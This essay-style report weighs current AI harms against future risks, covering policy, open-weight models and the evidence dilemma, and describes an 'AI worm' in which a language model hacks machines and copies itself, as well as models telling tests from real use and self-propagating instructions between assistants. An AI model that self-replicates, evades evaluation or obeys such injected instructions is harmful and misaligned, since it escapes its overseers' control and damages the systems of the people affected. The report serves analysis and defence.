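Silva argues that AI safety has overshadowed ethics, but ethics papers almost quadrupled in number and kept pace with the conferences' growth, staying at about 5 to 7% of all papers. So safety gained its share mostly from papers about neither subject. The two fields also have largely separate workforces. Roytburg and Miller found that so few authors link the fields that removing a small number would sharply increase the separation. Safety is therefore unlikely to have grown by hiring away many ethics researchers, though it may have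 attracted students who would otherwise have gone into ethics.

Silva's evidence on the papers' content is more troubling. Direct harms to society come up in 78% of ethics papers but only 11% of safety papers. Of 2,182 safety papers, eight mention race, none as a central topic. These counts come from titles and abstracts, so they miss anything mentioned only in the body of a paper. But if governments and companies increasingly rely on safety research to decide what to test, they will find little in it about discrimination, however many ethics papers there are.

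### Laws and public bodies

Britain's AI Safety Institute, a government body that tests AI models, is a good example in support of the distraction claim. In 2023, according to The Independent, Prime Minister Rishi Sunak said it would study everything from "social harms like bias and misinformation" to the most extreme risks. In February 2025 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed it the AI Security Institute, and his department said it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI* quoted Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of data and AI, as saying he was "deeply concerned".

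Kyle told members of parliament that the new name better reflected the priorities the team had "always focussed on", according to UK Parliament. His claim is hard to reconcile with what Sunak had promised. In a letter to the chair of the Commons science committee, Kyle (2025) said that other parts of the department would deal with bias, through programmes such as the Fairness Innovation Challenge. But the same letter announced a new team on criminal misuse, and gave fraud and child sexual abuse, both current harms, as examples of the institute's concerns. The institute dropped some current harms and took on more work on others three days after the Paris summit, where the American vice-president had dismissed talk of AI safety. The politics of that month may explain the change better than fear of extinction.

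The two concerns can compete for space on an agenda even when money is not scarce. At the 2023 AI summit in Britain, three of the four round tables on risk dealt with subjects linked to catastrophe, and only one with democracy, human rights and fairness. The organisers said other international forums and national governments were better placed to handle the remaining risks.

Recent laws, by contrast, have covered both concerns. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 bans some uses of AI, such as building facial recognition databases by collecting pictures indiscriminately from the internet, and sets rules for AI that screens job applicants or helps decide who receives public benefits. It also requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to test them, reduce large-scale risks and report serious incidents.

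California addressed the two concerns in separate laws. In September 2025 Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53, which makes large AI developers publish their plans for preventing catastrophes and report critical safety incidents to the state. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Two weeks later Newsom signed SB 243, which requires companion chatbot services to have procedures for users who talk about suicide. In 2025 Congress passed the Take It Down Act, which makes online platforms remove sexual deepfakes within 48 hours of a victim's request, but it has passed no comparable law on catastrophic AI risk.

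American state governments have mostly discussed current harms. *Regulating AI* (Migineishvili, Thakur and colleagues, 2026) compared reports from 18 state committees on AI with research papers on AI risk. Discrimination or toxic content appeared in 61% of the state reports, and fraud, scams and manipulation in 44%. No more than one report in six mentioned cyberattacks, weapons or mass harm. None mentioned AI pursuing its own goals against human wishes, while 48% of the research papers did. Most of these committees would probably have seen an AI worm as a remote concern.

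Mentions are only a rough measure of concern, and the committees often gave a risk only a few vague lines. They discussed AI's benefits in more depth than its risks, and for agriculture they named no risks. Of the 35 outside participants who informed New Jersey's committee, 19 came from industry and three from civic groups. The reports hardly mentioned fears of catastrophe, so enthusiasm for AI may have drawn more attention away from current harms than those fears did.

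The balance is different in AI companies' own safety policies. As Silva points out, the leading developers' policies focus on weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. Most set no threshold at which discrimination by a model would require the company to act, although NVIDIA's and Cohere's policies do include discrimination. A company could reply that discrimination is already illegal in areas such as employment and housing, while hardly any law covers loss of control. That reply is fair as long as nobody treats these policies as a complete account of what safety requires.

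Laws on the two concerns also tend to have the same opponents. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI covered bias, fraud, privacy and lost jobs as well as dangerous capabilities, and Narayanan sees it as an example of the two camps benefiting from each other even though they are reluctant to work together. President Trump revoked the order in 2025. His administration also proposed a broad ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation, which would have threatened laws on both chatbots and catastrophes. Congress rejected the proposal.

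### Measures that serve both

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found that safety and ethics researchers share several problems, including opaque AI systems and weak governance. Many measures could therefore help with both concerns.

Repairing software flaws quickly may be the best of them. Criminals use unrepaired flaws today to steal data and lock up hospital computers, and an AI worm could use the same flaws to spread. Microsoft released a patch two months before the WannaCry attack in 2017, but WannaCry still caused damage because many organisations had not installed the patch. A hospital that installs patches promptly protects its patients from ordinary criminals whether or not an AI worm ever arrives. An AI worm would make this work harder, though, because it could look for any flaw the hospital had missed.

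Independent testing before release could also serve both concerns. Outside testers could have checked whether Grok would undress people in photographs before millions of users could ask it to. With the same access, they could check whether a model can break into computers. Liability, a legal duty to pay for harm, would give developers a reason to act on what the testers found. It could compensate a family whose child died after using a chatbot, and make a company more careful about releasing a model that criminals might turn into a worm. Liability works less well for the worm if the damage is far more than the company could pay for.

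Incident reporting is useful because victims often see only their own case. Robert Dillon could not have known how many other people the police had arrested after a false face match, and the first company to find a worm on its machines might not know that other companies had it too. Regulators need reports from many places to notice either pattern.

Trippenbach and colleagues think that deaths linked to chatbots could lead to laws of this kind, including independent audits and protection for whistleblowers, and that regulators could later use the same powers against catastrophic risks. They compare this with environmental policy, where separate worries about air quality, wildlife and energy grew into one lasting agenda. But they admit that lawmakers could stop at symbolic bans or age limits for chatbots, which would calm the public without building any ability to deal with larger dangers.

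A shared measure also helps both groups only if lawmakers write it to cover both concerns. SB 53's reporting rules cover catastrophic risk, so they don't help someone like Angela Lipps, whom police arrested after a false face match. Testing has a similar gap, since Silva found that 94% of safety papers rely on automated measurements. These can show what a model does in a laboratory, but testers could not have learned from a score that police in Florida would treat a possible match as a case to confirm. They would have to study how people use AI systems as well as the systems themselves, which takes longer and costs more.

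### The dispute over open-weight models

The two concerns do conflict over whether governments should restrict open-weight models. The main argument for restricting them is that a release is permanent. The developer can't recall the copies or cut off a worm that runs a copy on the machines it captures. Users can also train the model to stop refusing harmful requests.

Nicolas Papernot, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto who worked on the AI worm experiment by Guan and colleagues, accepts much of this. He warns that attackers could build software around open-weight models to make them copy themselves, and that even fairly modest models could be dangerous. But he opposes restrictions, arguing that researchers need the same models to understand such attacks and build defences, and that they should get more access to advanced AI.

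There are practical reasons to agree. A researcher who has a model's weights can study how it works, run an attack thousands of times on an isolated network and train a program to detect that attack. The owner of a private model may refuse a researcher's requests because they look like a criminal's, or may change the model halfway through an experiment. Restrictions would also come too late for models people have already downloaded. If modest models are enough for a worm, limiting only the most powerful future ones would not remove the threat.

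Papernot's argument is weaker for models with abilities that no released model has yet. Defenders need time to find and repair flaws, while an attacker needs to find only one that is still open. If a new model is much better at breaking into computers, giving it to everyone on the same day favours whoever acts faster, which will seldom be a hospital with old equipment. Developers could instead give defenders early access and publish the weights later. Open models already trail the best closed ones by some months, so the delay might not have to be much longer than it is now. How much it would help depends on whether defenders used the time to make repairs and whether developers in other countries also waited.

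People who put current harms first have reasons both to support and to oppose restrictions on open-weight models. These models let universities and small companies work without the permission of a few large firms, which matters to anyone worried about concentrated power. Outsiders can also examine them for bias. But open image models let people make sexual deepfakes at home, where there is no company for a victim to complain to or sue. A restriction that slowed a worm might also protect some of those victims, while giving the largest AI companies more control.

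Early access for defenders has a similar drawback. Someone, most obviously the companies that own the models, would have to decide who counts as a defender. Large banks and security firms would probably get access first. A public hospital or a university in a poor country might wait much longer, although it may have the fewest other ways to protect itself.

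## Does visible harm today count against a danger that has not yet appeared?

Visible harm today does not by itself count against a danger that has not yet appeared. The argument that it does starts from the fact that AI already hurts people, through wrongful arrests, deepfakes and fraud, and concludes that a future danger such as an AI worm is unreal. That conclusion follows only if present harm somehow makes the future danger less likely. Few people state this argument outright, so it has to be written out before it can be tested. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* did this for three related arguments, without attributing them to particular people.

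### When is present harm evidence?

Evidence lowers the probability of a danger only if that evidence is less likely when the danger is coming than when it isn't. This follows from Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability.

Harm today is evidence against a future danger only if that harm is less likely when the danger is coming. Suppose, to use an invented number, that someone thinks there is a 10% chance of a serious AI worm in the next few years, and then learns that police have arrested people because of false face matches. If such arrests are equally likely whether or not a worm is coming, the chance stays at 10%. To lower it to about 5%, the arrests would have to be half as likely if a worm is coming as if one isn't, and it's hard to think of a reason why they would be.

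Visible harm today, if it bears on future danger at all, probably makes that danger more likely. Brauner and Chan, who trace present and future harms to the same causes, give the example of Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which threatened and insulted users after the company rushed its release. If companies are generally this hasty, today's harms make later ones more likely, but only slightly, because a false face match is very weak evidence of whether a language model can break into a computer. Brauner and Chan also compare AI with climate change, where people have to deal with air pollution now and prevent more extreme weather later. People don't treat the pollution as evidence against the extreme weather.

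A defender of the dismissal could add that today's harms come from AI's stupidity and that something so stupid can't be dangerous, or that governments will respond to today's harms with rules that also stop the later danger. Both premises are reasonable to debate, but the first is a claim about what AI can do and the second is a claim about politics. The visibility of today's harms doesn't strengthen either one.

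People who cite the intelligent computer virus in reply can make a similar mistake. The virus is a counterexample to the rule that whatever sounds like science fiction will never happen, but it doesn't show that human extinction is likely. Plenty of science fiction hasn't come true, and anyone who lists only the predictions that did will overestimate how often they do.

### Carlini and GPT-2

GPT-2, the language model that prompted OpenAI's 2019 dinner, was a good test of the claim that AI is too stupid to be dangerous. Carlini went to the dinner to argue against caution and was right that GPT-2 would do no damage, but only because it was "a bumbling incompetent fool". The people there who feared what later models might do had the better argument, even though nothing they feared happened with GPT-2.

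Carlini thinks that being right for the wrong reasons is worse than being wrong for the right ones. This makes sense if the question will come up again. Someone who said in 2019 that GPT-2 was safe because it couldn't write a working program would have known to reconsider once models could, while someone who thought it was safe because people always panic about new technology would have had no reason to reconsider, however good the models became.

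Research on biological weapons has followed a similar course. Carlini cites a finding by the research organisation RAND that the language models of the time gave no more help with planning a biological attack than the internet did. RAND warned that this might not hold for later models. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, by Bengio and colleagues, records that several developers added safeguards to new models in 2025 because they could no longer rule out that the models would help a novice make such weapons. This does not mean the developers found that the models would help. But RAND's finding was about particular models, which newer ones soon replaced.

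The sceptics of 2019 deserve some credit, though. A law against models like GPT-2 would have prevented no harm and would have delayed useful research. Checking each new model for dangerous abilities, as Carlini now recommends, would have helped.

Carlini wrote this account in the week between leaving Google and joining Anthropic, which sells language models and warns about them. Readers may want to consider that when judging Carlini's forecasts, but the point about reasons doesn't depend on who makes it.

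### If systems gain this ability, then what?

The GPT-2 story suggests a way to argue about future AI without first agreeing on how good it will get. Carlini proposes that if AI keeps advancing and models become highly capable, people should accept that things might go very badly and be willing to put some controls in place. A sceptic can agree to this while believing that the condition will never be met. In the same way, Carlini is certain that the earth is round but would agree that if someone conclusively proved it flat, the public should sue the officials who had covered it up.

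But people can agree to such a conditional without doing anything. Someone who is sure that the condition will never be met has no reason to prepare for it, and may refuse to admit when it has been met. The conditional is useful only when people can measure whether the condition has been met and have already settled who must do what.

Several AI companies have tried to write conditionals like this, known as if-then commitments, into their safety policies. For example, a company might promise that if tests find that a model can meaningfully help a novice build a biological weapon, it will guard the weights more closely and monitor users in real time. Such commitments led to the extra safeguards of 2025. The companies acted because they couldn't rule out the danger, which is a much lower standard than proof.

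The commitments have serious weaknesses. Most are voluntary, and according to Bengio and colleagues, they differ in what triggers them and what the company does next. Under the policies in force at the end of 2025, Meta would stop developing a model that reached its highest risk level, while Amazon would only withhold a model from the public until it had suitable safeguards. Models have also become better at distinguishing tests from real use, so tests could miss a dangerous ability that appears only after release.

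For an AI worm, a developer might commit to withholding a model's weights if the model can break into realistic networks and copy itself between machines without help, until defenders have had time to fix their systems. The developer would have to test for these abilities before release.

### How should people divide their effort?

Although the dismissal fails, current harms may still deserve priority. Whether they do depends on how likely the future danger is, how bad it would be, and how much good a bit more work would do on each problem. A simple model with invented numbers shows how these factors combine.

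Suppose a government divides 100 units of effort between a current harm and a future danger. Spending *x* units on the harm brings a benefit of 10√*x*. Spending *y* units on the danger brings a benefit of 100√*y* if the danger is real, so if the danger has probability *p*, the expected benefit is *p* · 100√*y*. The square roots represent diminishing returns, so four times the effort does only twice as much good.

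One more unit spent on the current harm adds about 5/√*x*, and one more spent on the future danger adds about 50*p*/√*y*. If one of these is larger, the government can do better by moving effort towards it. The best split is therefore the one where they are equal, which means that

√*x*/√*y* = 10/(100*p*).

The table gives the best split for four probabilities. For comparison, spending all 100 units on the current harm brings a benefit of 100.

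| Probability of the danger | Units for the current harm | Units for the future danger | Expected benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99 | 1 | 100.5 |
| 5% | 80 | 20 | 111.8 |
| 10% | 50 | 50 | 141.4 |
| 20% | 20 | 80 | 223.6 |

If the future danger has a 1% probability, people who put current harms first are almost entirely right, and ignoring that danger does next to no harm. If the probability is 10%, they are wrong to ignore it. The two sides could therefore want very different budgets even if they disagreed only about this probability.

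The current harm affects the split only through the figure of 10 in the benefit of working on it. If that work did twice as much good, the figure would be 20, and the best split at a 10% probability of the future danger would move from 50:50 to 80:20. That probability would still be 10%. A worse current harm is a good reason to spend more on it, but it isn't evidence that the future danger is less likely.

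In the model, a government that plans for a probability of 1% when the truth is 10% loses about 23% of the benefit it could have had, and it loses the same share if it plans for 10% when the truth is 1%. So the model doesn't support a general rule that worrying too much is better than worrying too little.

The model's square root makes the first unit of effort on any problem extremely valuable, so the formula always assigns some effort to the future danger. But some real defences may be useless until they are finished, as a vaccine is, and the right choice may then be to fund them fully or not at all. The model also treats work on present harms and work on the future danger as separate, although measures such as patching serve both, and it leaves out what other people are already spending.

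The model also doesn't distinguish between a loss that people can recover from and one that they can't. It treats all benefits as interchangeable, so it can't account for what the authorities owe to people they have already wronged.

### Tiny and unknown probabilities

The Pascal's wager objection applies even when the loss is finite. Suppose someone warns of a danger with a probability of only one in a million, but says it would be so terrible that the figure 100 in the model should be 10 million. One millionth of 10 million is 10, so the same formula gives this danger half the budget, as it did for a danger with a 10% probability. Someone could increase that share by describing a worse catastrophe.

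This objection is strong, and multiplying more carefully doesn't remove it. People usually can't tell a probability of one in a million from one in a billion, or be sure that the proposed remedy doesn't carry a risk of the same size. A reasonable response is to act only on probabilities that someone can defend with evidence, and to ask what additional work would achieve. By that standard, a claim about extinction through an unspecified route is hard to act on. The risk of an AI worm is easier to act on, because researchers have built one in a laboratory and its damage, though possibly very large, would be finite.

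Some critics reject the probabilities altogether. Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in their 2024 book *AI Snake Oil* that estimating the probability of a catastrophe from highly general AI is not meaningful, because "we have no past data to calibrate our predictions". They concluded that governments should not act on speculative estimates.

They are right that nobody can check such an estimate the way an insurer checks a forecast of car accidents. But any budget implies an estimate, even if the government declines to give one. In the example above, a government that spends 95 units on the current harm and 5 on the future danger is behaving as if the probability were about 2.3%. If it spends nothing on the danger, it is behaving as if the probability were zero, an estimate that also has no past data behind it.

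Some forecasts about AI are also much easier to check than others. Nobody can test today whether AI will end humanity in 2050, but researchers can test whether the next model breaks into a network that the last one couldn't. Forecasters then gain or lose credibility depending on the result. The conditional form helps here too, because it replaces a guess about the distant future with a series of measurements.

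### How long can people afford to wait?

Someone who accepts all this may still want to wait for better evidence. Whether waiting is wise depends on two times. Let *W* be the number of months between a clear warning and the arrival of the danger. Let *L*, the preparation time, be the number of months needed to put a defence in place once people have decided to build it.

If a defence takes longer to prepare than the warning allows, people are exposed for the difference, even if they decide to act on the day of the warning. With 6 months of warning and 18 months of preparation, they spend a year without protection. If they first study the problem for 6 months, they spend 18 months without it. But if the warning comes 24 months ahead and the defence takes only 6, they can study the problem for 18 months and still be ready on time.

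Waiting therefore adds no exposure up to a point, after which each month of delay adds a month. The visibility of harm matters less than people on both sides tend to assume. If the defence takes a long time to build, a danger may need attention before it is visible. Even a danger that is plainly coming may safely wait if the defence is quick to build.

Some preparations take much longer than others. Two months was too short for many organisations to install the patch that would have stopped WannaCry. Bengio and colleagues note that a major law typically takes years to draft, negotiate and put into effect, while the best AI systems improve significantly from month to month. Brauner and Chan thought that even twenty years would be little time to build the international institutions that AI will need.

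Warning times are harder to predict. Defenders may get some warning of a worm that runs on an open-weight model, because closed models usually gain an ability some months before open ones do. That might be enough time to patch the most important systems if their owners acted at once, but it would not be enough to pass a law.

Waiting also has a value, which a second invented example can put beside its cost. Suppose that *L* is already greater than *W*, and that one more month of study would settle whether the danger is real. If it isn't, people save *C*, the cost of a useless defence. If it is, they suffer *H*, the harm of one extra month without protection. Waiting is worthwhile when

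(1 − *p*)*C* > *pH*.

At a probability of 10%, people should therefore wait as long as the loss from a month of exposure would be less than nine times *C*, the loss from adopting the defence. For a drastic step such as a permanent ban on a kind of research, *C* is so large that waiting for evidence will often be right. Patching is useful anyway, so its *C* is small and waiting makes little sense.

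The weak point in this example is its assumption that a month of study settles anything. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, measures the abilities that could speed up AI research. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (November 2026) that these abilities are also getting harder to measure. If the same is true of other dangerous abilities, people who wait may have to decide with no better evidence than they have now and less time to prepare.

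### The evidence dilemma

Bengio and colleagues call this problem the "evidence dilemma". AI changes faster than evidence about its risks arrives. Governments that act too early may entrench measures that don't work or that do harm, but waiting for conclusive evidence may leave people unprotected. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* doesn't recommend how to resolve the dilemma, because its purpose is to assess the science without advising on policy.

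Evidence arrives slowly partly because the tests are poor. A model's laboratory score often doesn't predict how the model will behave when millions of people use it. Developers also know things outsiders don't, such as what went wrong in training, and have more capable models in-house than the public can use. Bengio and colleagues find robust evidence of harm from AI-generated media and of AI's effect on computer security. For dangers that depend on future abilities, they have to rely on theory, modelling and controlled experiments.

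Politicians and researchers have argued about how much evidence is needed before passing a law. Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, an earlier Californian AI safety bill, in 2024, writing that any approach "must be based on empirical evidence and science". Zoe Lofgren and other members of Congress had urged him to reject it, saying there was little scientific evidence that advanced models would cause mass casualties. The investor Martin Casado wanted no new rules until researchers understood what risks AI adds to those of existing computer systems.

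Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) replied to such arguments in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*. They accept that evidence is indispensable, but argue that the available evidence is lopsided because some harms are easier to measure than others and companies publish what suits them. Microsoft, for example, never released a public report on what had gone wrong with Bing. There is also no record of an unprecedented danger until it happens.

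Their example of the last problem is the space shuttle Challenger, which flew successfully nine times before it exploded in 1986. The successes helped persuade engineers that they could disregard safety warnings. But nine successes are weak evidence of safety, because a shuttle with a one in ten chance of exploding on every flight would still complete nine flights in a row about 39% of the time.

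Casper and colleagues also compare calls for more evidence on AI with the tobacco industry's tactics. In 1965, a cancer doctor told Congress not to act on smoking without "reasonably positive evidence". S. J. Green, a former head of research at British American Tobacco who had helped with its campaign of delay, later wrote that a demand for scientific proof "is always a formula for inaction and delay".

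The comparison with tobacco is only partly fair. By 1965 doctors had strong evidence that smoking kills, and the industry was denying a harm that already existed. That is more like a company denying a current AI harm than someone honestly doubting a future one. Tobacco companies misused the demand for evidence, but that doesn't mean everyone who asks for evidence is stalling. The ozone layer, which Casper and colleagues also mention, is a better parallel. Scientists predicted the damage before anyone had detected it, and the prediction gave people a reason to look for it.

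A very high standard of evidence can also weaken the case for acting on current harms. Casper and colleagues quote Jacob Helberg, a policy adviser at Stanford, who opposed action on AI discrimination because there "really hasn't been massive evidence" of it. People who dismiss future dangers as unproven may find others using the same argument to dismiss the harms they care about most.

### Rules that produce evidence

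The most useful part of the reply by Casper and colleagues is its distinction between substantive rules and process rules. A substantive rule limits what developers may do with AI, just as a ban on an ingredient limits what a food company may sell. A process rule governs how they go about it, like a requirement to print nutrition facts on the packet. Casper and colleagues accept that weak evidence can be a good reason to postpone a substantive rule, but they think it is a reason to introduce a process rule quickly, because the rule will produce the missing evidence.

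They list 15 such measures, including registering the most advanced models with the government, having outsiders assess their risks, protecting whistleblowers and reporting incidents. By their count, as of February 2025 the European Union had fully adopted nine, and Britain and the United States had each fully adopted one.

Without such rules, some of the evidence may never exist. Lawyers commonly warn companies against writing down the dangers of their products, because an opponent could use the documents in court. A company that follows this advice also has a reason not to investigate those dangers closely, so a government that waits for proof may never get it.

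The two sides are closer than the argument might suggest. Seventeen researchers whom Casper and colleagues criticise had asked for a high standard of evidence only for "highly committal policy", and few people would call a duty to report incidents highly committal. Newsom's record fits this distinction, since he vetoed SB 1047 but a year later signed SB 53, which consists mostly of process rules.

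The paperwork that process rules require burdens small companies more than large ones, and the information could lead to stricter laws later. Casper and colleagues answer that if stricter laws follow, it will be because the evidence persuaded lawmakers. That is a good reply to anyone who wants policy to follow the evidence, but it won't reassure a company that expects the evidence to be unfavorable.

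A more serious problem is that an early rule may fit the wrong danger. Some rules cover only models trained with more than a set amount of computing power. Bengio and colleagues point out that developers have since found ways to make a model more capable by letting it use more computing power when it answers, which these rules don't count.

*backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a December post on the forum LessWrong, cited a statement by Anthropic that most of its recent leading models had used no more than 10²⁶ calculations in training, and often considerably fewer. backslashN worried that this undermines proposals for international agreements that rely on monitoring large computing centres. Another user replied that Anthropic had said this about most of its models from that year, so the strongest ones may well have used more.

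Other measures also have problems. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that companies set common limits based partly on pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text after the first stage of its training. Within weeks, Anthropic's chief science officer replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), welcoming the idea but listing three drawbacks of basing a limit on loss. Loss also doesn't reflect the second stage of training, in which models learn to write code and solve scientific problems. A limit on loss alone could therefore miss improvements in the skills an AI worm would need.

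If a crude threshold for process rules misses a dangerous model, the government learns nothing about the model it most needed to know about. Casper and colleagues defend such thresholds by arguing that the worst outcome is some unnecessary paperwork, but that is true only when the threshold covers a harmless model. Lawmakers can reduce the risk of missing a dangerous one by letting a regulator change the threshold without a new law, which would also take months off the preparation time.

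## What would an intelligent computer virus be?

An intelligent computer virus would spread in the same stages as any other worm and differ mainly in how it breaks into each machine.

### How a worm spreads

A worm finds another machine, gets into it, copies itself there and starts the copy. Both copies then look for new machines. If every copy infects one more machine in each round, one copy becomes more than a thousand in ten rounds.

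Computer worms get their name from John Brunner's 1975 science fiction novel *The Shockwave Rider*, in which a program called a tapeworm spreads through a national computer network. Real programs of this kind already existed. In 1971 the engineer Bob Thomas wrote Creeper, an experimental program that moved between computers on a forerunner of the internet, and Ray Tomlinson then made a version that copied itself.

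On 2 November 1988, Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released the worm that made the idea famous. It got into machines through flaws in common network programs or by guessing weak passwords, then checked whether they already had a copy. Morris worried that administrators would fake the answer, so he programmed the worm to stay one time in seven even when the answer was yes. That was far too often, and copies piled up until machines could do nothing but run them. By a rough estimate, the worm reached 6,000 computers, a tenth of the internet at the time. According to the court record, Morris wanted to show how poor network security was. A popular account is that he wanted to measure the internet, but neither aim required bringing it to a halt.

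WannaCry began to spread on 12 May 2017 through a flaw in Windows. It used an exploit that the US National Security Agency had developed and that a group called the Shadow Brokers had put online a month earlier. Each copy looked for other machines with the flaw, locked their files and demanded a ransom. Hospitals in England cancelled thousands of appointments. The outbreak slowed within hours, after the British researcher Marcus Hutchins registered a web address that appeared in the code. He did not know at the time that every copy tried to contact that address and shut down if it got an answer.

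NotPetya followed on 27 June. The attackers, whom the American and British governments identified as the Russian military, hid it in an update for Ukrainian tax software. It spread through company networks with the same leaked exploit and with passwords it collected from machines it had already infected. It displayed a ransom demand, but victims couldn't recover their files by paying. Within hours it had reached firms far outside Ukraine, including the shipping company Maersk.

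### Why one patch can stop a worm

Every copy of a conventional worm breaks in by the same few methods, so a single patch protected a machine against WannaCry. The Morris worm worked only on two makes of computer running one family of operating systems.

A patch can stop a worm without reaching every machine. Suppose each copy would infect *R* other machines on average if none of them had the patch. If a share *v* of machines has it, each copy infects only *R*(1 − *v*), and the worm dies out if that number is below one. With *R* = 5, it dies out when more than 80% of machines have the patch. Epidemiologists use the same formula to work out how many people need a vaccine.

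Guan and colleagues write that patching the fixed set of flaws a worm exploits has so far been enough to interrupt its spread. NotPetya is a partial exception, because it could use stolen passwords to get into patched machines. But it still had only a few methods, which never changed, so once researchers had analyzed one copy, they could tell everyone what to block.

### Early warnings about a worm that finds its own way in

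In August 2016 the American military research agency DARPA held a contest in which computers attacked one another and repaired their own flaws, without human help once it had started. The digital rights group EFF welcomed the research but warned that someone might use such tools to create, "perhaps even accidentally", a new Morris worm that discovers unknown flaws as it spreads. Nextgov's *A word of caution for DARPA's cyber challenge champ* (2016) dates the warning to 4 August and attributes it to Nate Cardozo, Peter Eckersley and Jeremy Gillula.

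They asked researchers to consider what would happen if one of the contest's tools leaked, and to hold a conference on precautions like the one geneticists held at Asilomar in 1975, but they did not want a ban. The contest ran on a simplified operating system built for it, so its tools would have needed major changes to threaten ordinary computers.

A LessWrong user called syllogism took the idea further in *neural program synthesis is a dangerous technology*, which the forum's *Computer Security & Cryptography* dates to 12 January 2018. Computers had recently taught themselves chess and Go by trial and error, and syllogism feared that they might learn to write malicious software the same way. Each infected machine could then work on improving the virus, until the virus was finding new flaws faster than people could fix them. Syllogism advised readers to "think robot flu, not robot uprising",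 because none of this would need general intelligence.

The danger has developed differently. Language models learned to attack computers largely from text and code that people had written, and the worm that Guan and colleagues built used the same model throughout, without training a better one as it spread. But syllogism was right that a program could become dangerous in this way without being intelligent in most other respects.

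The forum post *Nonsuperintelligent AI threat* is undated, so it might be older or more recent than both of these warnings. It describes a virus that can read code, then asks how much smarter a virus would have to be to threaten the world as much as "a planetary EMP burst". An EMP, or electromagnetic pulse, is a surge of energy that can destroy electronics.

Judging by older worms, the damage a virus does depends largely on things other than its intelligence. WannaCry was not clever at all, but it spread widely because so many machines lacked the patch. The damage also depends on what a worm does after it gets in. A very clever worm that only sent spam would do far less harm than a stupid one that erased hospital records. Most worms damage software and data, which an owner with good backups can restore, whereas an electromagnetic pulse wrecks hardware.

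### What changes when a model chooses the attack

Guan and colleagues call a conventional worm's instructions "encoded logic" and an AI worm's "generated logic". An AI worm examines a machine, forms a theory about the machine's weaknesses and tries an attack. If the attack fails, the worm can use what it learned to try something else.

Attackers have long had software with large libraries of ready-made exploits. The hard part was choosing which exploits to use, combining several steps and recovering when one failed. That used to take a skilled person for each target, or a lot of programming in advance.

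A model can also use weaknesses that no patch covers, such as a default password that the owner never changed. A maker can repair a flaw in its product for everybody, but each owner has to find and correct the weaknesses in how their own machine is set up. These may differ even between machines with the same software.

The patching formula shows how much harder this makes the defence. For example, a worm whose *R* is still 5 might be able to try five different flaws, with 80% of machines safe from each. If the flaws are independent, only about 33% of machines are safe from all five (0.8⁵). Each copy then infects about 3.4 others, and the worm grows quickly. To stop it, defenders would have to raise the share of machines safe from each flaw to about 96%. In reality the flaws are not independent, since an owner who neglects one patch often neglects others, so more machines would be safe from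 all five. A model that often fails would also have a lower *R*, but even with both effects, patching one flaw would no longer be enough.

Publishing a repair could also become riskier, because a model can read the same security notice that owners use to fix the flaw. The worm in the experiment by Guan and colleagues used some flaws that had become public only after its model's training ended. Somebody else had found those flaws, so this is a more modest ability than the one EFF imagined. Patching promptly closes many of the ways in for a worm that can use only known flaws, but it can't protect anyone from a flaw that only the worm has found.

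An intelligent virus could also attack targets that aren't worth a human attacker's time. EFF gave the example of an unpopular internet-connected thermostat. A skilled attacker might need days or weeks to break into it and would gain very little, so its obscurity protects it. If a program does the work, the thermostat may be worth attacking. Many such devices can't receive patches over the internet, and others stay in use long after their makers stop issuing them.

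### What the model costs the attacker

WannaCry was a few megabytes, so an ordinary office connection could transfer it in under a second. A language model is far larger. In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026), agents copied models onto machines they had broken into. One of the smaller models had 27 billion weights, which take up 54 gigabytes at two bytes per weight, more than ten thousand times the size of WannaCry. At 100 megabits per second, the transfer would take 72 minutes. Compressed versions are smaller, but still far larger than a typical worm.

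The model also needs a powerful processor, usually a graphics processing unit (GPU), which most office computers and all thermostats lack. In the design by Guan and colleagues, captured machines with a GPU run the model and weaker machines send them queries, so the worm doesn't depend on any single machine. But it must capture some GPU machines, which are fairly rare, so defenders know which machines to protect first. The Hacker News advises companies to isolate their GPU machines from the rest of the network.

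An attacker could avoid all this by having the worm send its prompts to an AI company's model. The worm would then be small and could use a more capable model, but the company could block its access.

Working out an attack takes time, too. The worm in the experiment took a week to copy itself to about 20 machines, far slower than WannaCry, partly because language models make mistakes. They can see flaws that aren't there, or find a real one and then write code that doesn't work. Fewer than half of the worm's attempts to take control of a machine succeeded. Each failure takes time and may leave traces that a defender can notice. A defender may also notice a burst of AI computation on a machine that normally does none. Guan and colleagues didn't try to hide their worm, so a criminal's version might be harder to detect.

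These drawbacks will probably shrink as small models improve. For now, they make this kind of worm better suited to spreading through an organisation's network over several days than across the internet in an afternoon.

### Four things with one name

News reports use "AI worm" or "AI virus" for at least four different things. This report uses "AI worm" only for the one in the table's second row.

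| What it is | What the AI does | Who intends the harm | What could stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A conventional worm that AI helped to write | Helps with the code beforehand | The person who releases it | Patching the few flaws it uses |
| A worm that a model steers | Chooses the attack on each machine | The person who releases it | Dividing networks, cancelling stolen passwords, patching many flaws |
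| An instruction that copies itself between AI assistants | Obeys the instruction and passes it on | The person who wrote the instruction | Limiting what assistants can do |
| An AI system that copies itself for its own aim | Starts the copying and carries it out | Possibly no person | Guarding the weights, better training, shutting down copies |

A worm that AI only helped to write is as rigid as WannaCry. An AI company may be able to refuse the request for code, but it cannot influence the worm after its release. The danger is that more people could write worms, or write them faster. *Large Language Model (LLM) for Software Security* (2025) describes WormGPT, which is not a worm despite its name, as a language model that criminals built to produce deceptive emails and malicious code.

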